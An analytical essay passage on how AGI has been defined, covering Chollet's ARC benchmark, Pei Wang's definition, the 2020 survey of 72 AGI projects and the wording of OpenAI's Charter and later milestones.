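To make the definition testable, Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and must produce the second, including its height and width. In one puzzle the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another it is to extend a diagonal line so that it bounces off a red obstacle. The test-taker has three attempts at each grid, and only an exact answer counts. The score is the proportion of puzzles solved.

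Chollet designed the puzzles to control each term of the definition. To limit experience, he gave each puzzle only a few examples and wrote most of the puzzles by hand, so that developers could not generate endless practice material. To equalise priors, he used no language or pictures of real things. The puzzles assume only knowledge that developmental psychologists think is innate or nearly so: a grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. To make generalisation necessary, he gave every puzzle its own rule. Of the 1,000 puzzles, 400 are for training and 600 for evaluation. Chollet kept 200 of the evaluation puzzles private so that developers could not have seen them or used them to train a program.

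Chollet acknowledged several weaknesses in ARC. It does not measure how much generalisation each puzzle requires, and he had not shown that success on it predicts success at anything else. Hidden overlaps between the puzzles might allow shortcuts. His evidence that people could solve the puzzles was limited to the fact that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each one. In 2019 he thought no existing machine-learning method could make meaningful progress on ARC.

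The ARC score also doesn't capture everything in Chollet's definition. It counts puzzles solved, and ARC limits the examples within a puzzle but not what a system has learned beforehand or how much computing it uses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on ARC and its later versions, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and treats this as support for Chollet's approach. The finding does show that accuracy leaves out a great deal, but the survey compares cost with performance, whereas Chollet's formula counts information and leaves out computing costs, which he mentions only as a possible addition to other versions of the definition. If developers made a system cheap to run by building in a great deal of relevant knowledge, his formula would rate it lower because of that knowledge.

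### Adaptation under scarcity

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He uses "insufficient resources" to mean that the system has a fixed capacity and works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and an answer may be worthless if it comes too late. He uses "insufficient knowledge" to mean that the system must accept tasks and information of any content, including tasks it has no method for and facts that contradict its beliefs.

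For Wang, adaptation means trying to use past experience to handle the future as well as the system's limits allow. The attempt need not succeed, because the future may differ from the past. He therefore considers the opposite of intelligence to be a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct or an ordinary computer program, rather than an inability to solve problems. In a stable environment, a fixed program is often simpler and more efficient, so an intelligent system can perform worse than an unintelligent one.

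This definition differs greatly from those based on paid work, which Wang criticizes for never explaining why some problems require intelligence and others do not. If every problem requires it, AI is just another name for computing. If intelligence is required only for problems that machines cannot yet solve, a problem stops requiring it once a machine succeeds. His alternative also rules out a fundamentally different kind of superintelligence. A machine might solve many more problems than people can, but it would do so by the same principles.

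Wang disagrees with Legg and Hutter, who proposed universal intelligence, about whether a definition of intelligence should include resource limits. AIXI has unlimited computing power, and Wang observes that people do not usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility. Legg and Hutter consider resource limits in a definition either unnecessary, because all real machines have them, or wrong. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person for having a smaller brain.

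Wang asks whether a system can cope when time runs short. He does not propose dividing ability by brain size, so the rat example, though a good argument against doing that, does not apply to his definition. Legg and Hutter's framework would need a time limit to test what Wang asks about, because the environment waits for each action, and an agent that needs a century per move scores the same as one that answers at once. A definition of AGI meant to apply to useful machines has to take time into account.

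Wang's definition has the opposite weakness, because a system could adapt in the right way, fail at nearly everything, and still count as intelligent. A published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about intelligent animals and human experts.

### Two machines and two verdicts

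In all three accounts, intelligence is a matter of degree, so none of them defines AGI until someone adds a threshold, such as learning new tasks at least as efficiently as a typical adult. A system could then meet one of these definitions but not a performance definition, or the reverse.

Suppose a system has trained on enormous records of every office occupation and now beats the median professional at 95% of their tasks. Its abilities are fixed, and training it to play a board game with unfamiliar rules would take a hundred thousand examples, whereas a person could learn the game in an afternoon. The system meets definitions based on the share of tasks mastered if they require no more than median-level performance on 95% of office tasks. Chollet would attribute its skill to the data its developers used, and Wang would call it a computer program with a constant ability. Its universal intelligence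 could also be low if it cannot adapt even to very simple environments that are new to it.

A system might start out knowing little more than a small child, but learn any game, language or trade from about as much instruction as an adult needs, and in a similar time. When first switched on, it could not draft a contract or read an X-ray, so it would fail every performance definition that tests what a system can already do. It would meet the learning threshold, and if it could learn, within its limits, whatever it encountered, it would also meet Wang's definition. After some years of training, it might pass the performance tests too. A definition that counts what a system can learn to do, as well as what it can do now, would accept it from the start.

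*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares AGI definitions, warns that performance definitions may be so loose that existing systems easily meet them, while definitions based on acquiring skills may be so narrow that they measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. The second risk comes mostly from using ARC as the test, since Chollet's definition applies to any task people value.

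The two families of definitions are closer in real jobs than the hypothetical machines suggest. Laws change, employers adopt new software, and a new client may want something nobody has asked for before. A system with fixed abilities might beat professionals on a list of tasks drawn up in 2025 but fall behind them a few years later unless its developers kept retraining it, in which case the developers would be doing much of the adapting.

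## How the 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects and what they said AGI was for

The best-known count of AGI projects comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to human civilisation. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) defines AGI as AI that can reason about many different subjects, as people can. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum don't specify which people to compare it with or set a threshold, and they note that an AI can be general without being highly sophisticated. Counting projects requires a looser definition than testing for AGI, because a project can aim at a machine that nobody has yet built or measured. Using this definition, they identified 72 projects active in 2020. Three years earlier, Baum (2017) had found 45 in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence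 Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*.

The 2020 survey counted AGI projects partly because their number bears on risk. It cites a game-theoretic model in which several teams race to build AGI first and each can gain speed by neglecting safety. In that model, the danger grows with the number of teams and is also greater when they are about equally capable or care strongly about whose AGI wins. Judging whether those conditions hold requires knowing how many projects there are, how big they are and what their developers want AGI for.

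### How a project got into the count

Fitzgerald and colleagues collected most of their data between June and September 2020, using only openly published information. They started from the projects in the 2017 survey, others they already knew of, and suggestions from readers. They also went through 11 earlier technical surveys, the 2018 to 2020 issues of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, and the proceedings of the AGI conferences for the same years. They ran keyword searches on Google, Google Scholar, LinkedIn, Crunchbase (a database of companies) and GitHub (a site where programmers publish code). They searched only in English.

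To be counted, a project had to identify itself as an AGI project or be doing research and development on something considered to be AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. It also had to be active, meaning it had a visible update between 2018 and 2020. A blog post or website change was enough. The update did not have to show progress towards AGI, since a team might be keeping its research private.

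Because of the activity rule, the 72 projects were not all running at the same time. The count includes Uber AI Labs, which Uber closed in 2020, and Brain2Bot, a Nevada company that operated from 2015 to 2019. Astrum, a Canadian company that hoped to make AGI a reality within a decade, may have had no full-time staff after its founder took a job elsewhere.

The inclusion rule was also broad because it did not require projects to state AGI as their aim. Fitzgerald and colleagues treat a computer simulation of a brain as a type of AGI, so they counted Blue Brain, a Swiss project whose website gave its goal as detailed digital reconstructions of the mouse brain. They also counted ACT-R, a theory of human cognition with software for simulating it. They left out the US National Institutes of Health's BRAIN Initiative because they judged that it did basic neuroscience and was not developing AGI.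 The total of 72 therefore includes both projects that had declared the aim of building AGI and projects that the researchers thought might contribute to it, so it overstates how many had declared that aim.

The rule for deep learning was much stricter. Deep learning trains large networks of simple computing units on data, and work on it was growing very quickly by 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded groups that worked only on deep learning and related techniques unless those groups explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. OpenAI and DeepMind met this condition. The researchers left out Google Brain, a separate research group at Google, because they judged that it focused on narrow AI.

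The reasons were partly practical. There were far too many deep-learning groups to assess one at a time, and including them all would have shown little except that deep learning was popular. Experts also disagreed about whether the method could lead to AGI, and the researchers acknowledged that if it could, the field would look substantially different from the one they described. That caveat matters much more now, because the language models at the centre of the 2026 claims that AGI has arrived are deep-learning systems. They are built on the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google Brain had helped to invent in 2017. The survey followed its own rules in leaving out Google Brain, but the group's work has mattered more than that of most projects on the list.

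Fitzgerald and colleagues describe their results as one take on the field rather than a complete reflection of it. They publish an entry for each project, usually with the quotations they sorted into fixed categories. Readers can check individual decisions, several of which affect the totals.

### Where the projects were and how large

The projects had their leadership in 23 countries and some presence in 37. Thirty-two were led from the United States, five from China and four from the United Kingdom. Another four were led from outside China but had a Chinese partner or office, and six of the nine projects with a Chinese connection also had an American one. The figures for China are less reliable than those for the United States, since searches in English could easily miss a project that published only in Chinese.

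Private companies ran 39 of the projects at least in part, and universities ran 15. Six involved listed companies, six involved nonprofits and three involved government bodies, while seven had no formal institution behind them. These figures add up to 76 because four projects fell into two categories, including OpenAI, which had both a nonprofit and a for-profit part.

The researchers rated 30 projects as small, which meant about five full-time staff or fewer, and another 23 as small to medium, with about five to 15. Only four were large, with around 50 staff or more: OpenAI, DeepMind, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, a European research consortium. The largest projects had over 100 times as many people as the smallest, some of which appeared to be one person's hobby. Each project counts equally towards the 72, so the total is a poor guide to how much AGI work was under way.

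The count of 72 also overstates the number of independent efforts. Goertzel led two of the projects, OpenCog and SingularityNET. The neuroscientist Henry Markram had started both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran two of the five projects led from China. Pei Wang's reasoning system NARS and a variation on it by a member of his research team count as two projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues see such links as a sign that the community works together at least in part, which would make a reckless race less likely. The projects they first identified in 2020 had fewer of these links.

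Nine projects had a military connection, which for most was research funding, usually for an American university. The researchers found no sign that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. They add that a government would probably keep such a programme secret, so its absence from public records is only weak evidence that none exists.

The survey did not assess how close any project was to building AGI. It suggests project size as a rough proxy for capability but warns that this could mislead. Hutter's AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on universal intelligence, came from a project the survey rated as small.

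### Whether the field had grown since 2017

Nearly all of the 60% increase from 45 projects in the 2017 survey to 72 in the 2020 survey comes from better searching, rather than growth in the number of projects. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the 2017 survey lists mostly academic sources: 11 technical surveys, eight years of the AGI journal, seven years of conference proceedings, two online lists of projects, and searches of Google and Google Scholar. The 2020 survey added Crunchbase, GitHub and readers' suggestions, which are much better for finding small companies and lone programmers.

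Of the 45 projects in the first survey, 33 were still active in 2020. The second survey added 39, but 26 of these came from the new search methods: 14 through Crunchbase, 11 through GitHub and one through a reader. The old methods would have found the other 13, so repeating the 2017 search in 2020 would have produced 33 + 13 = 46 projects, one more than before.

The 2017 count of 45 projects was too low. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 survey, 24 had already been active in 2017, and the researchers found one more that had been active then but had since stopped. Adding these 25 raises the 2017 total to 70. Between 2017 and 2020, 13 projects ended and 15 began, bringing the total to 72.

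| | 2017, first survey's projects | 2017, revised | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| At least partly in private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| At least partly in universities | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Small projects | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| State a humanitarian purpose | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| State an intellectual purpose | 23 | 28 | 26 |

The revised figures change some of the apparent trends too. Adding the companies that Baum had missed to the 2017 data removes most of the apparent increase in private-company projects, which had seemed to more than triple. The decline in university projects remains, and Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute it mainly to project leaders who retired or moved to other work. Benefiting humanity was already a more common purpose than advancing knowledge in the revised 2017 data, although advancing knowledge was the most common in the first survey.

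The 2017 figure of 70 includes six projects that had no public presence that year. The researchers could date them to 2017 only because websites launched later gave an earlier start date. The 2020 figure of 72 includes no such projects, because any that were hidden in 2020 had not yet surfaced. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest there may have been about six, which would bring the 2020 total to 78. This is one reason they present 72 as a lower bound.

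The 2017 figure has the opposite problem, because a search in 2020 is more likely to find projects that survived. By 2020, 12 of Baum's original 45 projects (27%) had become inactive, but only one of the 25 later added to the 2017 list had. If the missed projects had ended at the same rate as the original 45, the 24 survivors would imply about 33 missed projects in 2017, and the revised total would also be about 78.

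Fitzgerald and colleagues doubt that they missed many ended projects, since profiles on Crunchbase and GitHub tend to stay online after a project ends. But they seem not to have counted every ended project they found. Automorph, for example, described itself as developing AGI, and its founder's LinkedIn profile shows it was active for several months of 2017. The survey lists inactivity as the only reason for excluding it, and does not add it to the 2017 total.

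These adjustments are imprecise, but they roughly cancel out, so the researchers' conclusion that little changed between 2017 and 2020 still holds. It applies only to projects that met their criteria. They excluded most deep-learning research, which was expanding rapidly in the same years.

### Projects that used AGI as a label

Besides the 72, the survey lists 39 projects that used AGI language but showed little or no work on AGI. (By coincidence, 39 is also the number of newly found projects and the number of projects in private companies.) Fitzgerald and colleagues describe most of these as small corporate projects and suggest that some may have used the term to attract attention, for example by ranking higher in web searches. They infer that AGI may have become a valuable brand even for people who were not working on it.

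Their own list supports this only in part. It gives a GitHub page for 31 of the 39, and many of these pages look like the work of students and hobbyists. They include a program that plays checkers, a library for handling dates and times, a degree project on detecting speech in audio, and several reading lists. Adding "AGI" to a page's tags takes almost no effort, and on pages like these it suggests enthusiasm or carelessness more than a business plan.

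A commercial motive is more plausible for the remaining eight. On Crunchbase, MetaQuants advertised an investment platform that used "Cognitive Computing with Artificial General Intelligence", and Cognitive Biotechnology used very similar words to promise new medical treatments. Neither had a working website. The researchers found no public evidence that any of the 39 were doing AGI research, but they acknowledge that some may have been doing it privately.

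The line between these projects and the 72 is not sharp. Drayker, a Brazilian project among the 72, apparently had one publicly visible team member and no code in its GitHub repositories, and expected to finish its first main projects between 2027 and 2030. Adding all 39 label-only projects would bring the total to 111. Dropping the 30 small projects from the 72 would leave 42, but would also remove serious theoretical work such as AIXI. OpenAI and DeepMind would be counted under any of these rules, so the uncertainty about the total matters little to a reader interested in who might build AGI.

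### What the projects said AGI was for

Fitzgerald and colleagues also recorded each project's stated purpose, which they call its goal. They used six categories:

- *humanitarian* (38 projects): to benefit humanity as a whole, for example by reducing poverty or disease;
- *intellectual* (26): to advance knowledge, or to build AGI as an intellectual achievement in itself;
- *transhumanist* (5): to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI;
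- *profit* (3): to make money for the builders;
- *ecocentric* (3): to benefit natural ecosystems;
- *animal welfare* (3): to benefit nonhuman animals.

The survey found no clear purpose for another 18 projects. With these included, the figures add up to 96 rather than 72 because some projects had several purposes. Of the 54 that stated any, 35 stated one, 16 stated two, one stated three and two stated four, for a total of 78. The project with three was the Human Brain Project, which hoped to advance knowledge and help treat disease. The survey also counted it under animal welfare because simulated brains could reduce the need for animal experiments.

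The humanitarian group makes up 53% of all projects, or 70% of those that stated a purpose. Because of earlier writing about AGI, the researchers also looked for two other purposes, military advantage and personal benefit to the builders, but no project stated either.

Companies and universities tended to describe their work differently. According to the survey, 26 of 45 company projects stated humanitarian purposes, while 12 of 15 university projects stated intellectual ones.

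| Stated purpose | Company projects (45) | University projects (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | 26 (58%) | 6 (40%) |
| Intellectual | 11 (24%) | 12 (80%) |
| None found | 12 (27%) | 2 (13%) |

The columns add up to more than 100% because some projects had several purposes. Soar appears in both columns because it had both a university and a company behind it. Universities stated intellectual purposes more than three times as often as companies, which is the clearest difference. The difference in humanitarian purposes is smaller, and with only 15 university projects, coding a few of them differently could remove much of it.

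The goals were hard to classify. Big Mother, a British nonprofit, counted as humanitarian because it wanted a publicly owned superintelligent machine that would broadly maximise human happiness. Graphen, an American company, also counted as humanitarian because it wanted to use AI technologies to "make an impact in real life". The software company behind Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge, wrote that AI could stretch human intelligence, which counted as humanitarian, but AIBrain's goal "to augment human intelligence with AI" counted as intellectual.

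Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that their classification of projects by purpose was especially open to interpretation, and they advise readers to treat these results more loosely than the others. Humanitarian purposes would still outnumber intellectual ones, 38 to 26 in the survey, if several projects were classified differently, but the rise in humanitarian projects from 33 in 2017 to 38 in 2020 may not hold up. Even projects that clearly belong in the same category may have different aims, since one could understand the benefit of humanity as prosperity and another as freedom or happiness.

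### Why so few mentioned profit

The survey classed only three of the 45 company projects as seeking profit, which Fitzgerald and colleagues think is probably an undercount. They coded only explicit statements by a project or its members, giving most weight to its leaders, and ignored the surrounding context and anything a parent organisation had said. So a company could market AGI to businesses without being counted as profit-seeking.

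Under the rule, the coders did not have to guess at motives. A company that sells a product may have an ultimate goal other than profit. SingularityNET described profit as a way to fund the use of AI for global good, and GoodAI, a Czech company, wrote that building AGI was not about making money.

But the rule also favours some purposes over others. A company has little reason to announce that it wants to make money, since people already assume so, and more reason to announce that it wants to help humanity, which may appeal to recruits, customers and regulators. University researchers write largely for colleagues and funders who expect contributions to knowledge. Some of the contrast between companies and universities may therefore come from differences between their audiences, which the survey cannot separate from differences in motive. The survey suggests that interviews with the people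 involved might reveal more.

The survey's choice of these three projects is also hard to explain. It defines the category as making money for the builders, but none of the statements it quotes for the three expressly mentions that. AGi3, Voss's company, wrote of "developing and commercializing" AGI. Curious AI, in Finland, offered its customers savings on their existing computer systems, and Xephor Solutions, in Austria, wanted to help its customers lead their fields in innovation. Cognitive Science & Solutions, an American company, wrote that it had plenty of opportunities to "monetize our technology", but the survey lists its purpose as unspecified. The figure of three is therefore unreliable even as a count of companies that publicly stated this aim.

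### Attention to safety

The researchers coded 18 projects as active on AGI safety because they made dedicated efforts to address it, 12 as moderate because they acknowledged the issue without such efforts, and four as dismissive. They did not have enough information to code the other 38. Fitzgerald and colleagues take the missing information as a strong sign of widespread neglect, though they allow that some projects may have worked on safety privately. Neglect is less worrying in a one-person hobby project than in a well-funded laboratory, and 53 of the 72 projects were small or small to medium.

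The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the 2020 survey describes a cluster of companies that were active on safety and wanted to benefit humanity, and a cluster of university projects that were not active on safety and wanted to advance knowledge. The individual entries do not show that companies in general paid more attention to safety. Ten of the 45 company projects count as active (22%), compared with five of the 15 university projects (33%). With moderate projects included, the shares are 44% and 40%. Both clusters exist, but many other companies had nothing to report on safety.

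The projects in the active category also did very different amounts of work. OpenAI and DeepMind collaborated on long-term safety research. Cognitive Science & Solutions qualified by describing its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Susaro, a small American company, counted as active because it promised unusually safe systems, although its founder had dismissed a class of AGI doomsday scenarios as "logically incoherent". Under the coding rules, a project that was both active and dismissive counted as active.

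### Later counts

No later survey seems to have repeated this method, so there is no comparable figure for any year after 2020. The closest successor is a list that the physicist Anthony Aguirre compiled around early 2025. It covers companies that had explicitly said they intended to develop AGI or superintelligence, either in public or in reply to a 2024 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. The list includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its length can't be compared with the 72 because it leaves out universities and hobbyists, but it is closer to a count of stated aims than the 2020 survey was.

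The 2020 survey included deep-learning groups only if they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. That rule would be hard to apply to Anthropic, which did not yet exist in 2020, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term. Anyone repeating the survey would have to decide whether a similar goal under a different name was enough.

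## OpenAI's stated goal and its economic definition

OpenAI's founders did not use the term AGI when they announced the organization on 11 December 2015. They gave its goal as advancing "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to make money (OpenAI, 2015). Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who signed the announcement, thought AI might in the extreme case reach human performance on "virtually every intellectual task", which they called human-level AI. They did not say outright that OpenAI would build it. They wrote that it would be important, when human-level AI came within reach, to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests, and they hoped OpenAI would become one.

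OpenAI also wanted AI to be widely shared. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement the same day, including the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own page, the sentence now ends at "as possible".

### The Charter and the capped-profit company

AGI became central to OpenAI's wording with the Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. It gave OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described developing such systems as the new mission, which confuses OpenAI's aim of building AGI with its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. Eight days after that report, OpenAI's strategy and communications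 director, Jack Clark, used a vaguer term in written testimony to Congress, giving the goal as ensuring that "powerful artificial intelligence" benefits all of humanity (Clark, 2018).

By March 2019 OpenAI had decided it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. It set up a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, under the control of the original nonprofit's board. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even at the expense of their own stake. The Charter's wording could therefore affect their returns, and the definition of AGI became more important once OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used the term.

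In the same announcement, OpenAI (2019) worded its mission in two ways. One was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". The other was "ensuring the creation and adoption of safe and beneficial AGI". If nobody ever built AGI, OpenAI would have failed only at the second version of its mission.

### Reading the definition phrase by phrase

The Charter contains no test for *highly autonomous*. One could measure autonomy by how long a system works without help, how often people have to correct it, or whether it chooses its own goals. The choice matters when judging current systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) analysed work that the company's researchers delegated to coding agents, AI programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successfully completed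 tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. One correction in a day's work might be acceptable in a junior employee, but it is not obvious whether a system that needs it is "highly" autonomous.

Because the definition uses the plural *systems*, many specialised programs could meet it together, as in the 2019 survey of researchers. Apart from the name AGI, the definition doesn't require any one of them to be general.

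The Charter's phrase *outperform humans* does not specify which humans, although a definition about work suggests people who do that work for a living. It is also unclear what counts as outperforming them, since a translation program might produce slightly worse text than a professional in a thousandth of the time. The Charter sets no cost limit, so a system could qualify even if hardly anyone could afford to use it.

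In the Charter's phrase "most economically valuable work", *most* normally means the greater part, but the phrase can also mean the work that is most valuable. Fortune (2024) paraphrased the definition as systems that can perform "the most economically valuable work". A system that surpassed surgeons and fund managers but not drivers or shop staff might meet that version while covering less than half of all work. The Charter does not include "the", which favours the usual reading, but that reading does not specify whether to count tasks, hours or wages.

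The phrase *economically valuable* leaves out unpaid work, and pay for other work depends on where people live. Weighting work by wages worldwide therefore favours what people do in rich countries, whereas farming in poor countries would count for much more if work were weighted by hours.

Physical labour seems to count, because the definition refers to "work" rather than cognitive work. In the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues quote a similarly worded goal that plainly included physical labour. Sanctuary AI, a Canadian robotics company, aimed to create general-purpose robots that can "autonomously perform most economically valuable work". But "most" means that a system need not do every kind of work. If work is measured by wages, software without a robot body could meet the definition in a country where desk jobs account for well over half of all wages.

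### When automation lowers the price of work

Automation can also change how much a kind of work is worth. In an invented economy, employers pay $100 billion a year for work, of which $60 billion goes on work that AI can do better than people. If AI then does this work for a tenth of the old price, its share of all economically valuable work changes as follows:

| | Work AI does better | Other work | AI's share |
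|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | $60 billion | $40 billion | 60% |
| After, with the same amount of work | $6 billion | $40 billion | 13% |
| After, with five times as much of the cheaper work | $30 billion | $40 billion | 43% |
| After, valued at the old prices | $60 billion | $40 billion | 60% |

At current prices, the AI meets the definition only until employers start using it, even though its capabilities don't change. To keep its share above half, employers would have to buy nearly seven times as much of the cheaper work. Higher wages for the remaining human jobs would make this even harder.

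OpenAI expects automated research to "bring down the cost of advanced intelligence", so it is working towards the fall in prices that causes this problem. It also predicts in *Research acceleration* that, as automation progresses, its own researchers will similarly spend a larger share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

Fixing the prices and the list of jobs at a particular date would solve the problem, but someone would have to choose the date. Most people in 1800 worked on the land, and machines now do much of that work far better than people can. If the date were 1800, modern farm machinery might come close to meeting OpenAI's definition, apart from its limited autonomy. A date shortly before AI began to affect wages seems the most sensible choice, because people still recognise that economy and AI had not yet changed it. Without a fixed date, AI might have to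 master new jobs as quickly as people moved into them.

### Building AGI or helping someone else

OpenAI's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, and it aims to build AGI for that purpose. It wrote in its Charter that it would try to build safe and beneficial AGI directly, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

The Charter's best-known promise, which follows from this distinction, is that OpenAI will stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI made this promise because it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without enough time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

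This is an unusual promise for a laboratory to make, since it could mean abandoning its own project when success seemed near. It is also hard to enforce. The Charter does not specify who decides whether a rival is value-aligned, and OpenAI would have a strong reason to find fault with a competitor that was about to win. Estimating the rival's chance of success would require agreement on what counts as AGI and knowledge of research the rival might be keeping secret. The words "before we do" also leave unclear what should happen if both laboratories are equally close.

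In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI restated the promise as a willingness to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if investors received reduced payouts or none. It attributed this to the Charter, although the Charter mentions assisting another project, not merging with one. A merger could leave OpenAI's staff and investors with a share in the combined organisation, whereas assisting a rival might not.

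### How the aim looked in 2020

The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office for *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, published in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020. Hao (2020) reported that employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. Their estimates differed widely, and staff mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond, but half the laboratory bet that AGI was likely within 15 years.

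That was a bold forecast, but it was far from the Charter's trigger, which requires a better-than-even chance that a single rival will succeed within two years. If the forecast is read as an even chance of AGI within 15 years, with the same risk each year, the chance within two years is about 9%, and that figure covers every laboratory in the world.

In a passage quoted by Slashdot, Hao described OpenAI's goal as being the first to create AGI, "a machine with the learning and reasoning powers of a human mind". In its Charter, OpenAI instead defined AGI in terms of work rather than resemblance to a human mind, and said it would also count its mission as fulfilled if it helped someone else create AGI. Wanting to be first is still compatible with the Charter, in which OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence over AGI's effects.

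Hao found a "misalignment" between what OpenAI said in public and how it operated in private, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). Its summary of her article also says that OpenAI linked pay to its Charter and that Brockman, the chief technology officer, recited the Charter like scripture. Even so, OpenAI's staff did not necessarily agree on what AGI was. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, an interview after the 2023 board crisis, Hao recalled an early joke that every employee would give a different answer about what AGI was and what they were trying to do. She argued that a mission built on such vague terms is open to ideological interpretation. Her claim that the term is "not actually defined" goes too far, since OpenAI had published a definition in 2018, but two employees could accept that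 definition and still disagree about whether a given system is AGI.

The 2020 survey relied on OpenAI's description of itself. Fitzgerald and colleagues added "private corporation" to the nonprofit label from the 2017 survey because of OpenAI's capped-profit company. They recorded OpenAI's purpose as humanitarian, citing its wish for AGI that "leads to a good outcome for humans" and whose benefits are spread as widely and evenly as possible. They did not list profit as a purpose, even though early investors could receive up to 100 times their money. This follows the survey's coding rule and fairly reflects the 2019 announcement, in which OpenAI presented returns to investors as a way of paying for the mission.

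The survey rated OpenAI as active on safety because of its mission to build safe AGI and its collaboration with DeepMind. The collaboration is better evidence because it shows work being done, while a mission statement is easy to write. Neither the survey's classification nor its method could test Hao's claim that OpenAI behaved differently in private.

OpenAI's commercial plans also changed quickly. In March 2019, it intended to focus exclusively on new AI technologies rather than commercial products, and hoped to work out how to make a return only after creating safe AGI. By the summer of 2020, it had launched an interface that let customers use GPT-3, its latest language model. In Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020), Brockman called GPT-3 OpenAI's first general-purpose AI system with an immediate commercial use. His claim was about GPT-3's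 range and did not imply that the model came close to the Charter's definition of AGI.

### Levels and milestones

By April 2024 OpenAI's website also carried a different definition. *Our vision for the future of AGI* described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or work. A program that answered questions better than people but acted only on request could meet this definition but not the Charter's. A large collection of specialised machines, each excellent at one job, could meet the Charter's but not this one.

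In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale of five levels for tracking progress:

1. chatbots, which can hold a conversation;
2. reasoners, which can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools;
3. agents, which can spend several days acting on a user's behalf;
4. innovators, which can help to invent things;
5. organisations, which can do all the work of an organisation.

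OpenAI put itself at the first level and close to the second. The scale describes autonomy in more detail than the Charter does, but it ranks kinds of activity rather than shares of paid work. A system that made discoveries only in chemistry might count as an innovator even if it could do very little of the economy's work.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI reorganised again. Its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its company became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must advance a stated mission and consider everyone its business affects. OpenAI's *Our structure* still gives the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, held a livestream at which the company set target dates for automating its own research. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI would do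 research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028.

OpenAI reached the first target on time. *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is much easier to check than the Charter's definition of AGI because it covers one occupation and includes a rough task length. But it does not specify how often the system must succeed, and it requires little autonomy.

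Descriptions of the March 2028 target vary more. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes an AI that can handle entire research projects autonomously, and Fortune (2026) describes one that could set its own research questions. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) said only that AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by then, alongside its researchers. If AI did half the research in 2028 while people still chose all the questions, OpenAI would have met Altman and Pachocki's version of the target but not Fortune's.

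An automated AI researcher would not necessarily be AGI, since AI research is a tiny part of the economy. OpenAI cares about it as a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as in I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. The company admits that it does not yet know how to do this safely. When *Research acceleration* came out, the programmer Simon Willison joked about the idea's prominence at OpenAI: "I think it's their new AGI" (Willison (2026), in *Research acceleration*).

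### From AGI to superintelligence

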